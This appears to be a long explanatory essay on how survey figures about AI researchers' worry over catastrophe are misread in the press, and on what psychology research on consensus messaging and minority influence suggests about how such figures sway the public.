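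Words are equally vague when survey respondents have to choose between them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered chose "negligible" and most of the rest chose "substantial". A scientist who chose "substantial" might have meant 5 percent or 50 percent, so we can't tell how worried these scientists were, or whether the field is more alarmed now than it was then.

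### A percentage inside a percentage

Numerical answers avoid that difficulty, but readers can confuse shares of people with probabilities. In the statement that 38 percent of researchers give at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, the 38 percent is a share of people, and the 10 percent is the minimum probability each of them gave. A reader who remembers only the first number may think that 38 percent of researchers *expect* the outcome, while one who remembers only the second may think that researchers as a group put the chance at 10 percent. AI Impacts warns against the same confusion when it cautions against reading a median estimate of 5 percent as "5 percent of researchers."

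Some readers may multiply the two numbers and conclude that the chance of disaster is 3.8 percent. The product is the lowest average probability the group could have given, not an estimate of the danger. Suppose 38 of a hundred researchers say exactly 10 percent and the other 62 say zero. The average is then (38 × 10 + 62 × 0) ÷ 100 = 3.8 percent. At the other extreme, if the 38 were all certain of disaster and the other 62 gave figures just under 10 percent, the average would be just under (38 × 100 + 62 × 10) ÷ 100 = 44.2 percent.

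The threshold share alone is compatible with any average between those two figures. Grace and colleagues reported that the average on this question was 9 percent and that one in ten respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. "One in ten" is a share of people in that sentence, but it is a probability in "38 percent of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster." An article that used both sentences could confuse even an attentive reader.

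Academic writers also change these statements when they repeat them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a separate survey of AI experts, states that roughly 40 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes". If this refers to the long-run question, it rounds 38 up to 40, replaces "at least" with "more than", and substitutes a broader category for an outcome whose stated example was human extinction. The change from "at least" to "more than" matters most, because so many people answer exactly 10 percent.

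### Two meanings of "one in three"

Müller and Bostrom also ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. As in the later AI Impacts surveys, respondents assumed that highly capable machines would one day exist and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In this poll, the machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the average percentage each group assigned to the two worst outcomes.

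| Group | Replies | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Attendees of conferences on human-level AI | 72 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

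Müller and Bostrom summarised the bottom row by writing that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three". That figure is an average probability, whereas the "one in three" in reports of the 2022 survey of language researchers is a share of people. The events also differ, because "on balance bad" could cover a future in which AI makes life somewhat worse, while the 2022 survey asked about a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. A reader who saw the two claims ten years apart could easily think the second confirmed the first. Rounding hides some of the difference, since 31 percent and 36 percent both become "one in three".

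The average for all respondents also depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of the conferences on human-level AI, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, sent 72 of the 170 replies and were the most pessimistic group. The most-cited authors put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five, and of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent. Those figures are better for reporting the views of leading AI scientists, though only 29 people in that group replied.

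### From "plausible" to "fear" to "will"

The 36 percent result reached the public mainly through Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly report on the field, which included it in April 2023. Michael and colleagues had shortened the survey statement to "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" for use in charts, dropping the word "plausible". Respondents saw only the full statement. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, used the shortened wording when it reported that 36 percent "worry" that AI decisions "could cause nuclear-level catastrophe".

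Other outlets made the respondents sound more alarmed. Fortune's *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) described them as "warning" of the danger. Reich's *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster* and Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* both used "fear" in the headline. The body of the Electronic Specifier article went further, claiming that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI *will* cause such a catastrophe this century. IT-Online, a South African site, carried the same sentence, and both articles attributed the data to Atlas VPN, a company that sold internet privacy software.

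The survey supports none of these stronger verbs. Someone can think an event plausible without expecting it, as most people do with a house fire. Respondents did not say whether they were afraid, and agreeing with a statement in an anonymous questionnaire is not a public warning. A large majority of respondents also expected their field to have a good effect on the world. "Will" is the most misleading, because it turns a judgement that something could happen into a prediction that it will happen. If a third of the field had predicted a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, the survey would have been far more alarming.

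The word "fear" exaggerates what the 36 percent said, but the headlines may also have hidden some worry among the other 64 percent. Several respondents complained that the comparison with all-out nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36 percent probably underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI.

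The International Business Times reported in a headline on the study by Saeri and colleagues that one in five "think" AI could develop dangerous capabilities, an error that probably made experts sound less worried than they were. The headline could be based on either of two figures in the study. One is the panel's average probability of 21.5 percent that such capabilities would cause catastrophic harm. The other is the 21.6 percent of all the experts who included dangerous capabilities when asked to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most.

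The article printed 21.5 percent, so its headline probably turned an average probability into a share of scientists. It also put the figure in a list of the experts' "top five concerns", but the list showed the five risks that the panel had rated most severe. One of them, competition between AI developers, was not among the five risks that experts chose most often. Their most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8 percent.

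The 21.6 percent would not have supported the headline either. Each expert could name only three of the 24 risks, so, as with the University College London question about a single greatest worry, they could leave out risks they took seriously. The average risk would get 12.5 percent, and dangerous capabilities got much more than that. The study did not ask experts whether AI could develop dangerous capabilities at all, so it does not show that four in five doubt it, as the headline suggests.

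## Does hearing that a minority of experts is worried raise concern or lower it?

Hearing that a minority of experts is worried can reasonably raise or lower a person's concern, depending on what they believed beforehand. Suppose two people read that 38 percent of the AI researchers who replied to a large survey see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. One of them had assumed that no serious scientist worries about AI catastrophe, and she will probably become more concerned. The other had gathered from the news that most AI scientists are frightened. He learns that most of the respondents gave lower estimates, and he may relax.

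A simple model shows how large the two effects could be. Suppose a person guesses that G percent of experts are worried, then hears that the figure is S percent. If she fully trusts the new figure, her estimate of expert concern shifts by S − G, and her own belief in the danger shifts by a fraction b of that, where b measures how closely she follows the experts. If b is 0.24, as one experiment on climate change found, and S is 38, a person who had guessed 10 would raise her belief by (38 − 10) × 0.24, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a person who had guessed 70 would lower hers by (70 − 38) × 0.24, or about 8 points. If they only half trusted the survey, both changes would halve. In an audience whose guesses averaged 38, the rises and falls would cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that nobody had reacted.

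### Does belief rise smoothly as agreement grows?

The value of 0.24 comes from Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*. They asked 847 Americans to imagine surveys in which 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief from 0 to 100. On average, belief rose by 0.24 points for every extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50 and 99 percent. Belief rose across a wide range of levels, not only near unanimity, and among both Democrats and Republicans.

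Individual responses were much less regular than the average. For about a quarter of participants, more agreement lowered belief overall. When the imagined share went from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of them became less convinced. Some of this is probably noise, because people who rate the same thing twice on a 100-point scale often give slightly different answers. But some people may find near-total agreement suspicious.

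The lowest level in this experiment was 50 percent, so it did not test a minority. The same slope may not continue down to 38 percent or 10 percent.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, studied small minorities, though theirs were sceptics who doubted an environmental problem. In their survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, even modest dissent reduced support for policies to deal with the problem. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people already assume very high agreement, and that a stronger consensus would not increase support unless the sceptics almost stopped voicing their doubts.

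That result is compatible with a smooth rise because the two teams made different comparisons. Orchinik and colleagues compared levels of agreement with one another, while Aklin and Urpelainen also compared them with saying nothing. If a person's guess G is close to 100, any real figure will disappoint her, but 90 percent will disappoint her less than 80 percent.

People do not always guess so high. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, people who had received no information thought that 72 percent of scientists agreed that global warming was under way, but the figure in a survey of scientists was 95 percent. Asking for a number may itself remind people that scientists sometimes disagree, which someone reading about a policy may not consider. A communicator who does not know what the audience assumes cannot predict whether a figure will raise or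 lower its concern.

The sceptics in the environmental experiment offered reassurance, whereas the minority of AI experts is alarmed. If people react to any unexpected dissent, a fairly small share of alarmed experts could unsettle an audience that assumes experts consider AI safe. But people may also more readily accept a minority that tells them they need not change anything, and the environmental experiment does not rule that out.

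### Accepting the figure without changing one's mind

People revise their estimates of what scientists think much more readily than they revise their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* is a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but raised their belief in the facts by only 0.12. These messages all reported strong agreement, so a message about a minority might well have a smaller effect.

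*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports the same gap for vaccination. Consensus messages raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, and the size of the shift depended on their prior beliefs and their trust in scientists. People who perceived more agreement also tended to support vaccination more, but the researchers found no evidence that changing people's perception of agreement changed their support.

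Distrust of the survey may explain part of the gap. Almost two-thirds of the people who received the climate survey's results doubted that the results represented all scientists who knew about the subject. Of these doubters, 85 percent said one reason was that the sample, American scientists who had published in top journals, was unrepresentative. Someone who suspects that worried AI researchers were more likely to answer the survey by Grace and colleagues could likewise give its 38 percent little weight. In *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, Harris, Sildmäe and Hahn suggest presenting the opinions of a sample of scientists as one way to make such a message more credible.

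### A divided field looks less competent

Telling people what share of scientists agree also affects what they think of the scientists. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, each extra percentage point of agreement raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias, meaning their tendency to take a position whatever the evidence, by 0.11 points. The scientists who disagreed also seemed slightly more skilled and more biased as agreement grew.

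Both inferences make sense, because skilled, honest experts should converge on the truth, but experts will also converge if they share a prejudice. These impressions of skill and bias accounted for 45 percent of the total effect on belief in climate change in one sample, 40 percent in a second and 9 percent in a third. The size of this share is therefore very uncertain, though skill mattered most in all three samples.

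A split among AI researchers could make the whole field look less able to answer the question. Going by the climate figures, a drop in agreement from 97 to 50 percent would make the scientists on the agreeing side seem about 7 points less skilled. A reader who learns that AI researchers are divided might therefore discount both the worried researchers and the calm ones. She would then fall back on what she already believed, so the division can leave her unmoved even if she accepts the survey's numbers.

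Background information can undo some of the damage. Orchinik and colleagues gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science that did not say whether humans were causing climate change. The paragraph raised belief by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the agreement figure. This is harder for a writer on AI to do, because the study of AI catastrophe is young and has no comparable record.

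### The word "minority" and the number

*Levels of consensus and majority and minority influence* (Martin, Gardikiotis and Hewstone, 2002) compared messages from majorities of 82 and 52 percent with messages from minorities of 18 and 48 percent. The majority had more influence at both sizes. It kept this advantage when participants saw only the percentages, but lost it when they saw only the word "majority" or "minority". The advantage depended on participants learning that more than half of people supported the position.

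In *Group consensus in social influence*, Gardikiotis, Martin and Hewstone (2005) described majorities and minorities as "large" or "small" and found that large groups had more influence than small ones, whether they were majorities or minorities. When they used percentages instead, the majority had more influence than the minority at both sizes.

So "a large minority of AI researchers is worried" may persuade more people than "a small minority", while readers may mainly learn from "38 percent" that the worried are outnumbered. The wording of a fixed share can matter here as much as it does with "one in three". Because the halfway mark is important, the choice of survey question also matters more than it should. On two similar questions in the 2023 survey, the share of respondents at or above the threshold was 47 percent and 51 percent, and a reporter could write "a majority" only about the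 second.

A minority can also benefit from being small. Martin and colleagues gave some participants strong arguments and others weak ones, and the quality of the arguments made a difference only when they came from the 18 percent minority, apparently because people examined that group's case more carefully. A small alarmed minority with a good case could benefit from this, but a survey figure alone gives readers no arguments to examine. These experiments were also about the opinions of people in general, and readers may treat a minority of experts differently.

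### The nearest tests on AI

No published experiment seems to have told people what share of AI experts is worried and then measured whether their own concern changed. The two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) used a similar method, but their messages were about AI's benefits rather than its dangers. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement, which increased their favourable beliefs and hope, and these in turn increased support for AI research. This suggests experts' views on AI can influence the public, at least when the experts agree.

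The closest test on the topic of danger is an informal poll that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran in 2024 and reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They asked roughly 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the probability again. One argument was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

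In Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising poll participants' estimates of the risk. It said that the median members of several expert groups often gave substantial credence, "e.g. 0.4% to 5%", to extinction or similar disempowerment. But before reading any arguments, the median participant had put the risk at 11 percent, and the mean estimate was 24 percent. The obvious explanation, which a reader offered in a comment on the poll, is that people moved their estimates towards the lower one attributed to experts. Grace and Young presumably meant 5 percent to sound alarming, but it was below the starting estimates of more than half the participants and so gave them a reason to worry less.

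It may not have had that effect on everyone. Earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. To match the experts' 5 percent, people who say 1 percent would have to raise their estimates and people who say 15 would have to lower theirs. Grace and Young put their data online, so someone could check whether participants below and above 5 percent moved in opposite directions.

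The poll's ranking of arguments is shaky because the sample was small. An even split of the 500 participants would give about 45 per argument. Across the poll, 20 percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent kept them the same, so a typical argument would have moved about nine people up and seven down. A few different answers could have reordered the list. The poll also tested a typical expert *probability* rather than the share of experts who are worried. Fewer people might lower their estimates on hearing that "38 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance," since that probability is higher than 5 percent.

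An earlier round also suggests that reporting both sides could reverse the effect of a warning. When Grace and Young first printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. A fair article about an alarmed minority will normally include the majority's reasons for being less alarmed, and readers may remember those reasons best.

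### Warnings without a head count

Other studies tested warnings that did not say how many experts agreed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, or stressed its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about that danger without reducing concern about harms such as bias and job losses, which still worried participants more.

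Those experiments are evidence against the fear that any mention of extinction makes people dismiss the subject. Longer arguments also seem to raise concern modestly. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), reading a long essay on AI risk raised people's concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the gain lasted a month. The effect was similar whether or not readers already knew the subject.

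Familiarity did seem to matter at the Harvard talk in March 2026. Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate rose by one band, to 60 to 80 percent, after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

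All the familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. They probably heard more that was new to them. But the audience was self-selected, and Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two people who ran the survey, so attendees might have felt some pressure to report more worry, even anonymously. The result shows that sympathetic newcomers can become more worried after an hour of argument, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of a sentence in a newspaper.

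Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI could mobilise the public, using 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is compatible with the headline experiments, since someone can find extinction more plausible after reading about it and still do nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. Telling people how many experts are worried would not remove any of those obstacles. They also cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many of those who hear that a minority of experts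 is worried will already say they are worried too.

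## How can a minority change a majority's mind?

Readers can learn from a survey figure how many experts are worried, but minorities usually win people over by arguing with them, often for years. Serge Moscovici, a psychologist in Paris, made this a research subject in the late 1960s by asking how people with no authority or credibility sometimes convince everyone else, as Galileo eventually did. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied how majorities put pressure on individuals. Solomon Asch, for example, had shown in the 1950s that many people will agree with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line.

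### Calling a blue slide green

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment that started the field. In 1969 Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux put people in groups of six and gave them a colour test, which showed that everyone had normal vision. Each group had four ordinary participants and two confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters. The group then looked at a series of slides and named the colour of each. All the slides were blue and differed only in brightness, but the confederates called them green.

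In some groups the confederates said "green" every time. In others they said it for two-thirds of the slides and "blue" for the rest. A control group had no confederates, and its members answered in private. Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. The table gives the percentage of participants' answers that were "green".

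| Who called the slides green | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two of six, inconsistently | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | – | 12.07% |
| Four of six, every time | – | 40.16% |

In a 1969 experiment, two people who consistently called blue slides green led the others in their group to answer "green" only about one time in twelve. When the two were inconsistent, they had almost no effect. Even an inconsistent majority had slightly more influence than a consistent minority, and a consistent majority had four times as much.

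Afterwards, participants sat alone and judged colours that ran gradually from clearly blue to clearly green. Those who had heard the consistent pair started saying "green" sooner than the control group, and this was most common among people who had not given way in front of the others. In the 1976 study, only the consistent minority had this effect. The consistent majority changed what many people said in the group, but not how they judged colours when alone.

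### Comparing answers or checking the slide

Moscovici explained the contrast with his conversion theory. He argued that when a majority disagrees with someone, she compares herself with them. She wonders why she doesn't see what they see, and she may go along with them to end the awkwardness, but she pays little attention to the slide. Once she is alone, her own judgement is the same as before. Psychologists call this kind of agreement compliance.

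She responds differently to a minority. At first she assumes that the two people saying "green" are wrong. But they keep saying it and seem sure, so she begins to wonder whether they have noticed something. She looks harder at the slides to check, which Moscovici called validation. She still avoids agreeing aloud, because that would make her look odd too. If she changes her mind, the change, called conversion, shows up later, in private or on a related question, and she may not be aware of it.

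Some later experiments fit this account. In 1985 Personnaz and Guillon staged discussions about abortion, then played each participant a recording and asked what they had been thinking and feeling. As the discussion went on, people facing a lone opponent directed a growing share of their critical reactions at the arguments, while people who were outnumbered directed a growing share at their relationship with their opponents. In 2003 Tafani and colleagues had confederates define "drugs" in an unusual way. A majority won more public agreement, but a minority did more to change participants' underlying idea of what a drug is, and its effect was still detectable ten days later.

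### The afterimage experiment

The colour test given after the slides could not show whether people saw colours differently or had just got used to the word "green" after hearing it many times. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tried to rule out the second explanation by using afterimages. Someone who stares at a blue patch and then looks at a white screen sees yellow-orange, while a green patch leaves red-purple. Participants did not know this, so they could not adjust their answers to match.

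Forty-six women at the University of Paris each sat in a dark room with a confederate of the experimenter. Both privately wrote down the colour of a blue slide and of its afterimage. The experimenter then showed each participant invented results from earlier sessions, in which either 81.8 percent or 18.2 percent of people had seen the slide as green. The confederate called the slide green aloud 15 times, so she appeared to hold either the majority or the minority view. Finally, the participant recorded both colours again, first with the confederate present and then alone.

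Hardly anyone said "green", and no participant admitted being influenced. But the afterimages moved towards red-purple in the minority condition and not in the majority condition. In a second run, with 14 women in each condition, the average on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple rose from 5.10 to 6.59 in the minority condition and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 in the majority condition. Taken at face value, these results mean that a minority changed what people saw without their noticing. Moscovici and Personnaz called the effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

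Other researchers could not reproduce the contrast. Butera and colleagues report that Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found the same shift whether the confederate spoke for a majority or a minority. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), who tested only minorities, found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. In 1995, Robin Martin identified a probable cause of the shift. The original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it more closely would see more green. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way, towards the complement of blue, and again it made no difference whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority.

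Moscovici and Personnaz had replied to Doms and Van Avermaet that the majority's effect appeared only after the confederate left the room, and that her leaving might have caused it. That objection does not explain Martin's result. Most likely, a strange claim makes people look again, whoever makes it. The afterimage experiments therefore give little support to the idea that minorities have a special power to change people's minds without their awareness.

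### Better thinking, even if the dissenter is wrong

The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed a different benefit of dissent. She argued that people who disagree with a majority assume it is right and fear its disapproval. The stress narrows their attention, so they think mainly about the majority's answer. When a minority disagrees with them, people feel less stress because they assume it is wrong and have less to fear from it. They can then think about the problem more broadly and may find answers that neither side had suggested.

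Nemeth and Wachtler tested this in 1983 with a puzzle. Participants saw a standard figure and had to say which of six more complicated figures contained it. Three did, one obviously and two less so. In each group of six, either four or two people were confederates, who all picked the obvious figure and the same difficult one, which was right in some groups and wrong in others. Participants who faced four confederates more often copied their pair of answers. Those who faced two found more correct figures that nobody had pointed out, even when the confederates' difficult answer was wrong. They did not give more new wrong answers, so they were not just trying to be different.

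*minority influence theory* (2010), a summary of Nemeth's research, extends the claim to juries and companies, arguing that dissent leads to better decisions on the whole. Evidence from working teams is less encouraging. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* cites a 2003 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which teams that disagreed more about the task tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.23 across 25 studies). That may be partly because struggling teams argue more. General disagreement is also not the same as a minority holding out against a majority. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, proposed that dissent makes teams more innovative only when their members take an active part in decisions.

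If Nemeth is right, alarmed AI researchers could improve their colleagues' work even if no catastrophe is coming, for example by prompting them to test systems for behaviour they would not otherwise have looked for. But she designed her argument to hold whether or not dissenters are correct, so it gives no reason to think that the alarmed researchers are.

### Consistent without being rigid

The slide experiments suggest that a minority has to be consistent, but it can do that without repeating one sentence. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki let participants name more than one colour for each slide. Some confederates always said "green". Others followed a pattern, such as "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones. Participants found the second group more confident and more perceptive, and gave more "green" answers after hearing them. The varying answers seemed to follow something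 real in the slides, whereas plain repetition could look stubborn.

Gabriel Mugny studied that danger with texts attributed to political minorities, including ecologists and anti-militarists. In the rigid version, the group was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every subject, while in the flexible version it was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers judged the two equally consistent, but they openly agreed more with the flexible one. The two versions generally had about the same effect on indirect measures. In a few other studies, a minority that seemed dogmatic pushed people further away from its position.

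People probably react this way because they look for a reason why someone persists in an unpopular view. They have cause to look into the issue if the reason seems to lie there, but they can dismiss the person if it seems to lie in her. Moscovici and Personnaz say the early experiments used two confederates because participants could have written off one person as eccentric. In another experiment, in 1984, Mugny first showed participants that the task involved optical illusions. The minority then had no effect, even on indirect measures, while the majority had more influence than usual. Participants could now assume that the minority had been fooled, which suggests how easily an explanation of this kind can end a minority's influence.

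People can explain away alarmed AI researchers' views in similar ways, such as by saying that they have read too much science fiction or want attention for their work. The researchers also disagree about numbers, and someone who hears "10 percent" from one and "99 percent" from another may decide that the researchers don't know what they are talking about. Judging by these experiments, they should be more persuasive if they agree that the danger is serious and if their individual estimates change for reasons an outsider can follow. A researcher who lowers her estimate after a safety method works well is consistent in the same way as the confederates whose answers followed a pattern. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI experts.

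### What the pooled experiments show

In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the results. The experiments measured opinion directly or indirectly. If a minority argues that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, a direct measure asks people whether they agree, either in public or in private. An indirect measure might ask whether *individuals* are mainly to blame, so that people can move towards the minority without realising it.

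Compared with hearing no message, hearing a minority's message shifted people's answers toward it by a small or moderate amount on direct questions and by significantly more on indirect ones. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions and equal influence on indirect ones. Minorities had about the same effect on direct questions whether people answered in public or in private, and majorities changed private opinions too, contrary to Moscovici's prediction. These results do not quite match the common textbook claim that minorities change private opinion and majorities change public behaviour.

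Wood and colleagues think that people avoid agreeing with a minority on direct questions because they do not want to side with a group they look down on. In one of their experiments, students who learned that a minority they disliked shared their opinion moved away from that opinion. The gap between direct and indirect questions was clear when the minority was an unusual social group, such as radical feminists, but disappeared when it was described only by a statistic, such as "18 percent of the population".

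That exception matters for AI because most people learn about the alarmed minority as a percentage, so they have less reason to be embarrassed about agreeing with it. But there is also no reason to expect a large hidden change of opinion among readers who say they are unmoved.

Other researchers doubt that minorities and majorities influence people in different ways. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) proposes one rule for both, in which influence depends on the strength (status, for example), immediacy (closeness in space or time) and number of its sources, multiplied together. Each extra person adds less influence than the one before. If influence grew with the square root of the number of people, for instance, four dissenters would have twice as much influence as one, and a hundred would have ten times as much as one. By this rule, a minority of AI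 experts would gain influence from its status and lose influence because it reaches most people at a distance.

The claim that minorities make people think harder also holds only some of the time. In four experiments from 1987, Diane Mackie found that people thought more about a majority's arguments than a minority's, and that their opinions stayed changed for at least a week. Martin and Hewstone suggested in 2003 that the difference depends on self-interest. British participants examined a majority's case more closely when it argued for the single European currency, which they expected to harm them. They examined a minority's case more closely when the subject was voluntary euthanasia, which they didn't see as a threat to their interests. However, Butera and colleagues cite studies in which opinions formed by thinking hard about a minority's arguments lasted longer, held up better against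 counterarguments and predicted behaviour better than opinions formed under a majority's influence.

### Research since 1994

Research on minority influence has slowed. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, counted 238 studies published between 1960 and 2011 and only 33 more by the end of 2020. Her review still relies on the 1994 meta-analysis for its overall picture. It concludes that minorities can influence majorities, but only under a narrow range of conditions that nobody has fit into one theory.

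One of the newer experiments resembles the situation of someone reading about AI experts. Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral Attitude Change*, asked 180 students at Bielefeld University in Germany for their views on an unconditional basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Two-thirds of the students first read five strong arguments against it, and the rest read none. The researchers told half of the readers that the arguments came from "a majority of 80%" of students at the university, and the other half that they came from a "minority of 20%".

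Students who read the arguments were more hostile to a basic income than those who did not, and the effect was as large when the arguments came from a minority as when they came from a majority. The minority had no extra influence on students' views of four other subjects, such as quotas for women in senior management. The researchers had expected some because, in a 1997 experiment by Alvaro and Crano, students who heard a minority argue for stricter gun control changed their views on gay men in the army rather than on gun control.

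The result is encouraging for a minority with a good case, since being outnumbered four to one did not weaken its arguments. But the experiment had no group that saw only the percentage, so it does not show what effect the 20% figure would have had alone. Many students also paid little attention to the percentage. When asked at the end, only 87 of 122 correctly remembered whether the arguments came from a majority or a minority.

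### From the laboratory to the news

The original slide experiments put strangers in a room together, but much of the later research did not. *Lateral Attitude Change*, for example, used computers and written arguments. *The group dynamics sparking social change* (2023) notes that most studies have allowed little or no conversation between the minority and the people it was trying to influence. This may be a more serious limit than the artificial setting, because minorities seem to do better when people can talk. According to Prislin, groups that have to reach a joint decision often show open changes of opinion towards a minority, not only hidden ones.

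The 2023 paper reports three studies with 674 people in all. In one, a confederate argued for veganism during ten-minute student discussions about cutting carbon emissions. Participants who thought their group valued diversity were more favourable to vegan and vegetarian eating, and said their group listened more and looked harder for common ground with a dissenter. The researchers did not assign students to more or less open groups, so students who already liked vegan food might also have been more likely to see their group as open-minded. In *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process* (Hayashi, 2023), psychology students solved problems with computer-controlled partners. The students changed their perspective more when a new view came from a partner who had just joined than from one who had been there from the start.

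This research fits the debate among AI researchers fairly well. They read one another's papers, meet at conferences and work in the same laboratories, so a worried minority has years to state its position consistently and answer objections. The research fits the public less well, because the public is not the majority that the worried researchers disagree with. Someone reading a news report is outside the argument and has to decide how much to trust each group of experts.

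She may also regard even the smaller group as an authority. Psychologists usually define a minority as people with no special competence or status, partly to keep experts out of the category. In Moscovici and Personnaz's experiment, participants tended to see the confederate as less competent when she spoke for a minority, though the difference could have been chance. AI researchers already have a reputation for competence, which the people calling slides green did not have.

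Two experiments in which groups discussed a murder mystery suggest that a reputation for expertise helps. The researchers led some groups to believe that the dissenting members were experts. After the discussion, the majority in these groups made more accurate private judgements about the case, partly because they had thought about it more deeply. However, the groups' joint decisions were no better.

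A percentage in the news also lacks most of what made the laboratory minorities persuasive. Readers don't see the researchers hold firm under pressure or respond to a good objection, and they can't check the danger as participants could look again at a slide. If the report also gives the researchers' arguments, the order may matter. Horcajo, Petty and Briñol found in 2010 that people examined a minority's arguments more closely than a majority's if they learned how many people supported the view before reading the arguments. When they learned it afterwards, they examined the majority's more closely. A journalist who wants readers to think about the alarmed researchers' reasons might therefore give the figure first.

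People who reject a minority's view may still be persuaded later. In 2007 Tormala, DeSensi and Petty told students that either 86 or 14 percent of their fellow students supported a new university policy. Students agreed with the policy more when they thought that most others did. But those who resisted it because only a minority supported it, and who felt that this was a poor reason, became less certain of their own opinion and easier to persuade later. Something similar could happen to people who dismiss the alarmed AI researchers only because most of their colleagues gave lower estimates.

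## Do warnings from insiders carry more weight?

How people dissent matters, but so does whether they belong to the group they want to persuade and whether they stand to gain or lose if believed. Both factors are relevant to AI because some of the most widely read warnings of 2026 came from people who worked for the companies building the most advanced systems.

### Dissent from inside the group

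In 1982 the psychologists Anne Maass, Russell Clark and Gerald Haberkorn had politically conservative men discuss abortion with confederates who argued for a liberal position. Some of the confederates were men, so they differed from the participants only in opinion. Others were women, a "double minority" that differed in both opinion and social group. The participants' opinions moved further towards the liberal position when the confederates were men. They also thought the women had more of a personal stake in the subject.

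In 1996, Barbara David and John Turner reported experiments on views about rainforest logging in Australia. Participants with moderate views heard a message from an extreme group on their own side or the opposing side, described as either a majority or a minority. Messages from the opposing side tended to push participants further away under either label. Messages from their own side won them over, immediately when the group was called a majority, but mainly when they answered again some weeks later if it was called a minority.

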